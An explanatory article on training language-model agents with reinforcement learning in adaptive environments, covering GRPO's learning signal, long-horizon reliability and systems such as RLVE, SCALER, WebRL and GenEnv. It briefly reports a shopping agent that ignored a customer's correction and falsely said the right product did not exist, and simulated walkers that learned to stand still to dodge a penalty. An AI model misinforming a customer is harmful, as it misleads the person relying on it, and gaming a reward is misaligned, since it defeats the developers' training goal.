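# Training Language-Model Agents for Long Tasks in Environments That Adapt

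## Why fixed training tasks stop teaching an agent, and what reliability means

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools, running code or using websites, and choosing each action based on the results so far. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and an update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest setup, developers use a static dataset of tasks and checks. A good deal of research in 2025 and 2026 instead used environments whose tasks, structure or scoring change as the agent improves. One reason is that, under a widely used training method, the agent learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. When the set of tasks is fixed, more of them become tasks the agent always solves as training continues, and it tends to keep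 failing those it has never solved.

### One task and one attempt

A user asks an agent to book a return flight from Lisbon to Vienna and two nights in a hotel for under 600 euros, paying with a stored card. The agent can call a flight search, a hotel search, a calendar and a payment service. The environment is everything the agent interacts with in training: the request, the tools, the data behind the tools (seats left, room prices, the balance on the card) and the check that decides success. Here the check can be a verifier, a program that compares the final bookings database with the entries a correct booking would leave. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scored simulated airline and retail conversations this way.

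A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the request to the last message. The policy is the model in its current state of training. Because a language model samples its output at random, the same policy produces different rollouts on the same request. For example, it may book everything correctly in one rollout but pay for the flight in another before finding that no hotel fits the remaining budget. The policy's pass rate on the task, written p below, is the share of rollouts that succeed.

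*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a system whose hidden state changes with each action and which the agent sees only in part. The policy assigns probabilities to the next action given the history so far. In the trip example, the seat inventory is part of the hidden state, and the agent sees only search results.

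### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns the differences between rollouts into a training signal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

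advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the policy tries the Vienna trip eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes what the policy wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, and what it wrote in the six failed attempts less likely.

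If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. The numerators are also 0 if all eight succeed, because every reward and the mean are 1. (The standard deviation is 0 in both cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to it or simply set the advantages to 0.) The policy learns nothing from the rewards in such a group, even though all eight rollouts have to be run in full. It also learns less when successes and failures are unevenly split. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update from one task scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts succeed and 0.33 when only one does.

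### The chance of a mixed group

If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all G of them succeed is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. A group cannot do both, so the chance that it contains at least one success and at least one failure is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight this gives:

| Pass rate p | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
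|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | about 0% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | about 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

It is reasonable to treat rollouts as independent when the environment resets between them and the policy samples each one separately. A payment service outage that hit all eight rollouts at once would violate this assumption and produce uniform groups more often than the formula predicts.

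The table shows how a fixed task set becomes less useful as the policy improves. If training begins with the Vienna trip at a pass rate of 50%, nearly every group is useful. By the time the policy reaches 99%, twelve groups in thirteen provide no signal. A ten-city tour with a pass rate of 1% yields only one mixed group in thirteen, so it takes about a hundred rollouts to get one group with any signal. At 0.1%, it takes about a thousand. The tour can still become useful if skills from easier trips carry over to it, but a static dataset contains the trips of three, four and five cities that might build those skills only if somebody included them.

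Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured the waste on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems, where the arithmetic is the same as for agents. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, never solved 34.3% of the problems in eight attempts and always solved 17.1%. During training, the share of uniform groups fell slowly as group size increased, from 62% with four rollouts per problem to 48% with eight, 37% with sixteen and 31% with thirty-two. In a longer run of 1,000 steps with groups of eight, the share stayed near 48%. Problems become too easy only as fast as the policy improves, and this policy's accuracy on unseen problems had risen by only about three points.

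Developers can get more out of a fixed set of problems by choosing from it better, which is the main argument against building anything more elaborate. In one comparison by Koyluoglu, uniform sampling reached 40.2% accuracy, and dropping the never-solved and always-solved problems before training raised this to 41.2%. DAPO, which generates groups of rollouts, discards those that all succeed or all fail, and generates more, reached 42.5%, but it needed 137 rollouts per step where the others used 64. Koyluoglu's own method, which predicts which problems will give mixed groups and updates the prediction during training, reached 42.3% with 64. These gains are worthwhile and require no new problems, but selection can't get a training signal from a problem with a pass rate of exactly zero.

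Mixed groups don't guarantee progress either. Across ten ways of dividing up the rollouts, Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of uniform groups removed and the gain in accuracy. The variety of difficulty within a training step predicted the gain much better (a correlation of 0.88), but raising that variety directly improved accuracy far less than the correlation suggested. So the formula identifies tasks the agent cannot learn from but does not rank the rest.

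Grading errors can also make a group look mixed. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a grader flips each verdict independently 5% of the time, 34% of the groups in which all eight rollouts truly succeeded will look mixed. When the grader wrongly fails one of the eight rollouts, that rollout receives an advantage of −2.47, and training pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

### Why long tasks make this worse

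The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps, or the length of time, that it requires. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability q^t. At 99% per step, that is about 37% over 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the horizon at which the success rate falls to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(q). The success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps when q is 99%, and after about 693 when q is 99.9%. Once an agent is already accurate, a small improvement per step therefore lets it complete much longer tasks.

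A pass rate of 37% is excellent for GRPO, since about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. On a 500-step task, the same agent succeeds only 0.7% of the time, and about 5% of groups are mixed. An agent with 95% accuracy per step succeeds about as rarely on a task of just 100 steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the two bias the result in opposite directions.

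Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at chosen rates. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so a mistake made further mistakes more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, which suggests that it is a weakness of particular models rather than a general property of long tasks.

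An agent that recovers from errors, for example by reading an error from the payment service and trying again, can succeed at a rate above q^t. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The decisive error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Failed runs therefore often offered a chance to recover, but the sample included no successful runs, so the study cannot show how many similar errors agents caught in those.

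A separate difficulty is that the usual form of GRPO gives a single reward at the end and assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout. An agent that finds the right flight, picks a good hotel and then enters the wrong travel date at checkout gets a negative advantage on all of it, including the good search. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that when a single final score is spread over more decisions, it adjusts more of them together without showing which one mattered.

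*h1* (2025) uses a simplified model in which a task is a chain of skills. It shows that with a reward only at the end, training directly on the full chain needs a batch of rollouts that grows exponentially with the chain's length. Training on short chains first and then lengthening them avoids this exponential growth, and does as well as giving a reward for every step. The proof depends on the model's assumption that success at a shorter length carries over to the longer one, but it is still the clearest theoretical case for a curriculum, which is a rule for choosing which tasks, or parts of tasks, to train the policy on next.

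### Average success and reliability

An average pass rate hides a difference that matters to anyone who depends on an agent. Suppose Agent A solves every task 90% of the time, while Agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the remaining 10%. Three measures, here with k = 8 attempts per task, tell them apart:

| Measure | For a task with pass rate p | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
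| Average success (avg@k) | p | 90% | 90% |
| Success in at least one of k tries (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Success in all k tries (pass^k) | p^k | 43% | 90% |

Customers of Agent B can learn which trips to book by hand, but customers of Agent A have to check every booking. The formulas apply to each task separately, and the results are then averaged over tasks. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power instead would give 43% for both agents and hide this difference. If a task has c successes in n recorded attempts, the usual estimate of its pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n.

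Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench*. In 2024, agents built on GPT-4o solved fewer than half of its tasks on average and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight tries. Models have improved greatly since, but consistency has improved less than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. They define reliability broadly to include consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability and the severity of failures. Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, which gives Agent A 0.64 and Agent B a perfect 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so pass^k is the better guide to the reliability that matters for long tasks, which is succeeding every time, including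 when the task gets longer. Repeating tasks of one length tests only part of this. Testing the rest requires measuring how success declines with length.

Training can make a model more consistent on problems it can already solve without increasing the share it can solve at least once. With Koyluoglu's selection method, the model solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% under uniform sampling. The share solved at least once was the same within noise (75.0% against 75.5%).

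The two imaginary agents also differ in how much they can still learn. At p = 0.9, about 57% of Agent A's groups of eight are mixed, so GRPO can keep making it more consistent. Agent B produces no mixed groups, so it can learn nothing more from the fixed set, even though a tenth of its tasks remain unsolved.

### What can adapt, and who decides

Li and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between a dataset's fixed difficulty and the learner's changing skill. Difficulty is therefore the most obvious thing to adapt. A trip-planning task, for example, can be made harder by adding a city, tightening the budget or having the traveller change the dates halfway through. The simplest systems raise the difficulty level when the pass rate rises.

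Developers can also change the structure of the environment by adding or removing tools, making error messages more informative, or starting the rollout with the flight already booked so that the agent practises only booking the hotel and paying. These changes can make the task easier or harder to learn even if the goal stays the same.

The success criteria can also change during training. A verifier might at first give partial credit for a correct flight and later give credit only for the complete trip. When no program can check the result, as with a written travel plan, a judge (a language model that scores the work) can apply a rubric, a list of criteria that is usually weighted, and the rubric can change too. Changing the criteria changes what the agent learns to do, so a mistake here does more damage than a badly chosen level of difficulty.

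The decision to change the tasks can come from a fixed rule based on the pass rate, a person who plans the lessons in advance, or another language model that writes new tasks after seeing where the agent failed. Training depends more on good judgement when the choice of tasks is less restricted. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, observe that most adaptive methods either are limited to tasks a program can verify or need people to keep the generated tasks sound.

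### Ancestors in reinforcement learning

Researchers worked on adaptive environments well before language models became agents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that evolved alongside them. POET keeps a population of courses, each with its own walker, and makes new courses by randomly altering the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness of existing ones. It admits a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours courses unlike those it already has. A walker from one course replaces the walker on another if it scores higher there. On three of the hard courses that POET produced and solved, the best of five runs trained from scratch scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counted as a solution. Many of the walkers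 trained from scratch had learned to stand still in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling.

POET's score limits were set by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced them with regret. An adversary rewarded only for making the agent fail will build unsolvable mazes, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and rewards the adversary with the second agent's score minus the first's. An unsolvable maze brings no reward, because both agents fail. On two hard mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, against 10% and 0% for agents trained with the first kind of adversary. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, changed only the order in which the agent practises levels. Their method replays the game levels where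 the agent's predictions of its own reward were furthest off. It also mixes in levels the agent has not visited for a while, because their scores were computed for an earlier version of the agent. The method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games. GRPO has no network that predicts reward, so its users cannot use that score directly. Many use the pass rate p instead, and favour tasks where p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, is large.

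## RLVE: raising difficulty when a program confirms success

Prioritized Level Replay and the selection methods for GRPO choose among existing problems, whereas a program that generates problems can always supply a slightly harder or easier one. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such programs for *RLVE* (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments) and used a simple counting rule to decide when each should start generating harder problems. No person or language model judges anything during training. This makes RLVE the simplest case of an environment that adapts, and a good test of whether adapting the difficulty helps.

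### What an environment contains

The collection of 400 environments is called RLVE-Gym. Each environment has a text template, a problem generator, a verifier and an integer difficulty level d, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, the template asks the model to put a list in ascending order. The generator fills in a random list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or three at level 0, eight at level 10 and twenty at level 20. The verifier compares the answer with the output of a sorting program. Other environments cover multiplication, integration, Sudoku, graph problems and puzzles adapted from programming contests. The model is not allowed to run code, because the aim is to practise the reasoning.

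In every environment, Zeng and colleagues tried to make each easier problem part of a harder one. For example, a model that can sort any eleven numbers can also sort any ten. Raising the difficulty therefore extends the same skill and keeps exercising what the model learned at easier levels.

Many of the verifiers give partial credit. In a sorting problem, a list of the right length with x of its N numbers in the correct position earns (x/N)^10, so 18 out of 20 earns 0.35. A list of the wrong length earns −0.5, and an answer that the verifier cannot parse as a list earns −1. With partial credit, a group of rollouts with no correct answer can still contain different rewards, so the policy can still learn from it. However, Zeng and colleagues note in their code's documentation that plain pass-or-fail rewards sometimes worked slightly better in small training runs.

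### The threshold and the window

For each environment, the training program stores a lowest level l and a highest level h, both starting at 0. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a level at random between l and h, generate a problem at that level, and have the policy attempt it 16 times.
2. If the level was h, add the 16 attempts and the number of fully correct answers to two running counts.
3. Once there are at least 128 attempts at level h, work out the share that were correct. If it is 90% or more, raise h by one. If the range now covers more than four levels, raise l by one as well.
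4. Set both counts back to zero, whether or not h went up.

Suppose the policy is practising sorting at levels 17 to 20, on lists of about 15 to 20 numbers. The program waits until the policy has attempted eight problems at level 20, for a total of 128 rollouts. If 116 or more are correct, the range becomes 18 to 21, and the longest lists grow to about 22 numbers. If fewer are correct, the range stays the same and the count starts again.

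A threshold of 90% is cautious. If every problem at level h had a pass rate of exactly 90%, about 81% of groups of 16 would still be mixed, so the policy leaves a level while it can still learn a lot there. But the policy has already passed three of the four levels in a full window. If its pass rate on one of those has risen to 98%, only about 28% of the groups there are mixed. Those easier levels waste some rollouts, but they provide some protection if the policy struggles at the new top level.

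That protection matters because the rule never lowers the difficulty. If training on other environments makes the policy worse at sorting, the lists don't get shorter. The difficulty can also rise too early by luck. If the rollouts are independent, a policy with a true accuracy of 85% passes a given check about 4% of the time. The check is repeated after every 128 attempts, so the policy will eventually pass without having improved, and the difficulty will stay at the higher level. The chance of passing by luck is higher if some problems at that level are easier than others, because the 128 attempts come from only eight problems.

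Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, used a rule that can go both ways. After each training step it changes the difficulty of an environment according to

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

where β sets how fast the difficulty moves, and the result must stay between zero and the environment's highest level. If the policy forgets something, its accuracy falls below the target and the problems get easier. SCALER also stops using an environment for a while if its difficulty has not risen over the last ten steps, or if the policy has failed everything in it for five steps in a row. RLVE continues to draw equally from all its environments, including any where the policy is stuck. Xu and colleagues found that replacing their rule with random difficulty lowered accuracy, but they did not test a version that could only step up, so the value of stepping down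 remains unmeasured.

### Adaptive against fixed difficulty

To isolate the effect of adaptivity, Zeng and colleagues kept the environment the same and changed only how the program chose levels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared the adaptive rule with three fixed ranges: levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. They tracked the share of problems whose 16 rollouts did not all earn the same reward. They also measured accuracy on 4,000 new problems from the same environment, spread evenly over levels 0 to 19, and on 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training.

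With levels 0 to 1, the share of useful problems eventually fell to zero and both kinds of accuracy stopped improving. The two wider ranges always provided some useful problems, but the share was much smaller than with the adaptive rule, and the policy learned more slowly.

The narrowest and widest difficulty ranges were weak baselines, at least for sorting. Levels 0 and 1 both produce lists of about three numbers. At level 84, the list-length formula gives about 9,000 numbers, too many to fit within the model's 8,192-token answer limit. About a sixth of the levels between 0 and 100 were therefore impossible to solve completely.

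The range from 0 to 20 was a stronger baseline because it almost exactly matched the difficulty levels in the test on new problems from the same environment, an advantage a developer would not normally have. The adaptive rule still did as well or better on that test. So for a single environment, adapting the difficulty removed the need to guess a good range in advance, but did not clearly beat a good guess on the skill being trained.

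Guessing a suitable difficulty range is harder when there are many environments. In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained four models jointly on 256 environments. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and the other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason at length. After 400 steps with the adaptive rule, some environments had reached level 12 while others were still at level 0. They then trained the same models with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment, which covered every level reached in the adaptive runs. All four models did better with the adaptive rule.

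This result supports their argument that level 5 in one environment can be as hard as level 12 in another, so each environment needs its own range. It is weaker evidence that the range has to move during training. In an environment where the adaptive run got no further than level 2, 18 of the 21 levels in the fixed range were harder than anything the adaptive run attempted. A useful third arm would have given each environment its own fixed range, from 0 to the level its adaptive run reached. If that had matched the adaptive rule, the benefit would have come from setting the difficulty separately for each environment, not from changing it as the policy improved. The test may also have slightly favoured the adaptive runs, because the problems from the 50 held-out environments were all at levels 0 to 4, and only about a quarter of the problems in the fixed range were at those levels.

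### More environments, not just more problems

A single environment can generate unlimited problems. To test whether one is enough, Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with adaptive difficulty in every case. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Accuracy on the 50 held-out environments rose with each increase in the number of training environments, for all four models.

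Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments. The variety of tasks therefore has an effect separate from that of adapting their difficulty. A policy that practises only multiplication can progress to longer and longer numbers without learning much that helps with graph problems.

### The headline result

The best-known result from RLVE concerns a model that had apparently stopped improving. ProRL-1.5B-v2 is a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, using more than 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Zeng and colleagues continued its training on all 400 environments for 740 steps, which took about 1,100 H100 hours. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points:

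| Benchmark | Before | After RLVE |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 51.93 | 56.51 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 33.96 | 39.84 |
| OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 24.15 | 27.75 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 57.85 | 60.56 |
| BBEH (logical reasoning) | 7.27 | 9.10 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.90 | 27.49 |
| Average | 33.51 | 36.88 |

Continuing to train the same model on its old dataset raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using 3,600 H100 hours. None of the environments imitates a benchmark, so the gain from training in them shows that practice on artificial puzzles can improve performance on other kinds of problems.

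This comparison does not show how much adaptive difficulty contributed, because the two runs also used different tasks. One run used 400 new kinds of problem, while the other continued with a dataset on which the model had already trained for thousands of steps. Any new and varied set of problems might have helped. Isolating the effect of adaptive difficulty would require a third run that started from the same model and used the same 400 environments at fixed difficulty. The experiment with 256 environments included such a comparison for this model and three others, but it measured accuracy on held-out puzzles, not on these six benchmarks.

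Evidence also suggests that the old tasks were not exhausted. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from the same model and kept the same five families of tasks, but raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. Over 191 steps, the model's mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 63.03 and its programming score from 52.00 to 54.20. With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score reached 62.08 after 225 steps and then slipped to 62.02 by step 535. Even with 16 rollouts, 41% of the samples came from mixed groups. At least part of the plateau therefore came from the small groups and not from the fixed tasks. However, the 191 steps with larger groups took about 11,000 H100 hours, ten times as many as the RLVE run.

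Zeng and colleagues also tried RLVE on OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model that had learned to reason from worked examples but had had no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It finished about 2 points ahead of a copy trained for the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a dataset of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The RLVE copy was consistently ahead in programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K does not cover, and on most of the mathematics benchmarks. In this comparison too, the two copies trained on different kinds of task.

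Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested SCALER against RLVE and two static datasets. These are the average scores on five benchmarks, of which three test mathematics:

| Training tasks | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| MATH (7,500 problems) | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| RLVE | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

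RLVE beat both datasets with the larger model but lost to both with the smaller one. The smaller model's losses were mainly in mathematics, where the datasets offered direct practice. On BBEH, the logical reasoning benchmark, RLVE beat both datasets at both model sizes. An adaptive environment can keep producing problems of the right difficulty and still be a worse choice than a fixed set of problems closer to what the developer wants the model to do. Xu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because RLVE competed with their own system, SCALER, but SCALER's lead was also modest.

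### Why people wrote the environments

Zeng and colleagues first tried having leading language models write the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. Some templates were ambiguous, and some generators were slow or produced problems that were invalid or too similar. Verifiers also had to handle the many ways a model can write an answer.

The language models also struggled to exploit the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An environment that exploits this can set problems that it could not solve. For example, the integration environment differentiates a random function and gives the policy the derivative to integrate. The verifier then checks the answer by differentiating it. If the generator instead started with a random function to integrate, it might choose one whose integral can't be written in ordinary functions. The Sudoku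 generator starts from a completed grid and removes numbers, so it never has to solve a puzzle.

The quality of the verifier matters even more under an adaptive rule, because the verifier controls the difficulty as well as the reward. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers at random. A perfect policy would then appear 85% accurate and would pass only about 4% of the checks for raising the difficulty. It would spend most of its time on problems it had already mastered, and grading errors would be the only source of mixed groups. A verifier that accepts wrong answers raises the difficulty beyond the policy's real ability, and the rule never lowers it again.

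SCALER shows that some of this work can be automated if people have already done the hardest part, writing the problem statements and solutions. Xu and colleagues took programming contest problems that came with both and had a language model write generators for new inputs. They kept a generator only if several independent solutions agreed on the answers and the answers varied enough. They obtained 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems.

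### From single answers to agents

All the evidence for RLVE comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and SCALER's comes from models with 1.7 and 4 billion. In both, the policy reads one problem and writes one answer. It may reason for thousands of tokens, but it calls no tools, receives no new information, and does nothing that changes the state of the environment. The experiments also provide little evidence about reliability. Five of the six benchmark scores in the RLVE table are averages over repeated attempts, and the programming score counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so none measures how often the model solves a problem on every attempt.

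Some later projects have applied the idea to agents. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses tasks in which an agent builds or repairs a web page over several turns, and follows RLVE and SCALER in giving each environment an explicit difficulty scale.

*Ecom-RLVE*, a project that began at the PyTorch OpenEnv Hackathon, applies the approach to shopping assistants that search a catalogue, fill a cart and handle returns. A second language model plays the customer, and a program checks the result, for example by comparing the products, variants and quantities in the cart with a hidden list. One difficulty number controls twelve features of the task. From level 0 to level 12, the number of requirements rises from two to eight, the share of misleading search results from 0% to 24%, and the share of items that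 sell out during the conversation from 0% to 50%.

Difficulty in such a task is harder to put on a single scale than the length of a list. At level 1 of the cart task, the agent found and added one item in three turns. At level 8, it faced three items, several variants of each and a message full of typing errors. It chose the wrong air fryer filter, did not correct the mistake when the customer pointed it out, and then said that the right filter did not exist. The rule would record only a failure at level 8, not whether the agent needs practice with variants, with typing errors or with correcting its own mistakes. In an early trial, the developers trained Qwen 3 8B on the cart task for 300 steps and found that the level it reached rose steadily, but they reported no run at fixed difficulty for comparison.

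## GenEnv and CoEvolve: language models that write the next tasks

RLVE can make a sorting problem longer, but it can only produce kinds of tasks that someone has written a program for. A language model can write new tasks without such a program. For example, if an agent fails to carry out a request on a shopping site, the model can write similar requests that are easier or harder. However, a new request may be impossible, or the answer attached to it may be wrong. Developers therefore have to decide what the model should write about and how to catch its mistakes.

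### WebRL: new tasks from failed ones

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. They had only about 1,000 training instructions with worked solutions, so they used a language model to write more. They trained in phases, and before each phase the language model wrote new instructions based on those the agent had failed in earlier phases.

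Two filters then removed unsuitable instructions. The first kept instructions to which the critic assigned a value between 0.05 and 0.75. The critic is a network that predicts from the starting page how likely the agent is to succeed, so it can estimate difficulty before the agent attempts the instruction. For the second, the researchers read generated tasks, noted which ones WebArena could not support, and wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o to reject similar ones.

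The new instructions came without a program to check success, so Qi and colleagues trained a language model to give a yes-or-no verdict based on the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page. Its verdicts matched WebArena's own checks 80.8% of the time and human labels on 79.4% of 100 sampled rollouts. Judges based on GPT-4 scored 71% to 73%. Errors in about one verdict in five add a lot of noise to training, but they could not inflate the final results, because the test used WebArena's own checks.

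Llama-3.1-8B solved 4.8% of the 165 test tasks at first, 20.6% after imitating human demonstrations, and 42.4% after WebRL. DigiRL, a reinforcement-learning method with a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3%, but it also used a different update rule. A closer comparison used WebRL's training method with only the instructions from the first phase. That version improved more slowly and finished no higher than 34.5%.

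### GenEnv: a reward for the model that writes the tasks

The model that writes WebRL's instructions never learns from how the agent does on them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained the task writer as well. They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one as the agent and one as the environment model. They call the environment model a simulator, but its job is to write tasks, not to produce a website's responses. Each round has four steps:

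1. The environment model writes several variations of a training example. Each includes a request, the available tools, and a reference answer or another way to check the result.
2. The agent attempts the variations. For a tool call, it earns 1 if the call exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For a free-form answer, it earns a similarity score between 0 and 1, based for example on shared words.
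3. A program works out the share of variations solved, p̂, and uses it to reward the environment model.
4. GRPO updates the agent. The environment model trains on its own past tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward.

The reward in step 3, which Guo and colleagues call the α-curriculum reward, is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

where α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how fast the reward falls away from the target. A separate filter excludes any batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target when updating the environment model. Guo and colleagues do not report β, so this table shows two possible values for a batch of ten variations:

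| Variations solved | Reward if β = 1 | Reward if β = 10 | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 (too easy) | 0.85 | 0.20 | No |
| 6 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 (well matched) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 of 10 (too hard) | 0.78 | 0.08 | No |

The filter affects selection more than the reward does, because among the batches that pass, the reward varies by only 1% if β is 1 and by 10% if β is 10. If a batch has four variations, as in one of the comparison runs, it passes only when the success rate is exactly two out of four, so the reward is always 1.

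The reward is also slightly mismatched to GRPO, because it counts successes across different variations, whereas GRPO learns from mixed results on the same task. If the environment model writes two trivial variations and two impossible ones, the batch earns the maximum reward, but every group of rollouts has uniform results and gives the agent no learning signal. Guo and colleagues justify the target of 0.5 with a proof that the learning signal from one type of task is proportional to p(1 − p). The proof applies to a batch only if its variations are about equally hard.

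They also prove that, with enough attempts, the reward correctly ranks types of task by their distance from the target. Their bound requires 124 attempts on each type to guarantee less than a 5% chance of ranking a type with a 90% pass rate above one with a 50% pass rate. The bound is loose, so fewer would do in practice, but four attempts are clearly too few to rank tasks well.

### What GenEnv improved

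The "up to +40.3%" in the abstract means percentage points. It is the gain on ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, where the score nearly quadrupled:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | GenEnv | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 14.2 | 54.5 | 40.3 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7.0 | 41.8 | 34.8 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6 | 79.1 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |
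| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 14.3 | 16.6 | 2.3 |

(The text gives a gain of 20.4% on API-Bank, which does not match the scores.)

The two largest gains are weak evidence of progress on long tasks, because Guo and colleagues split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each turn of a BFCL conversation independently. An agent that got each step right 54.5% of the time, with no chance to recover, would complete ten steps in a row only 0.2% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, since an action can differ from the reference and still be useful, but the benchmark score doesn't measure how often the agent completes a task.

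GenEnv also beat three other 7B agents by wide margins, but their developers had trained them mainly to search or run code. The comparisons on a BFCL validation set are more informative. GenEnv scored 0.458, while an agent trained on a fixed dataset that Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped expand scored 0.438. Guo and colleagues say GenEnv did better with 3.3 times less data, but they count only its 544 original examples, not the tasks its environment model wrote during training. Four variations per example in each of ten epochs would add more than 21,000 tasks. The result still shows that a 7B model can write useful practice tasks for another 7B model without a stronger teacher.

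GenEnv tested the reward by having an untrained environment model write new tasks in every epoch. The full system beat this version by 12.3%, though it is unclear whether this is in percentage points or a relative gain. This is the only comparison that isolates the value of training the task writer, and it covers one benchmark. Another version used tasks written before training began, but it also replaced GRPO with proximal policy optimization, so its lower score can't be attributed to the fixed tasks alone.

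The agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. The average response these tasks required grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch. These trends suggest the tasks became harder as the agent improved, although length is only a rough measure of difficulty.

### CoEvolve: exploring where the agent went wrong

GenEnv guides its task writer with the agent's success rate, which does not show why the agent failed. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a language model the agent's full rollouts and has it explore the environment before it writes a task. It uses the multi-turn part of BFCL and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email, calendar and music that an agent controls by writing code.

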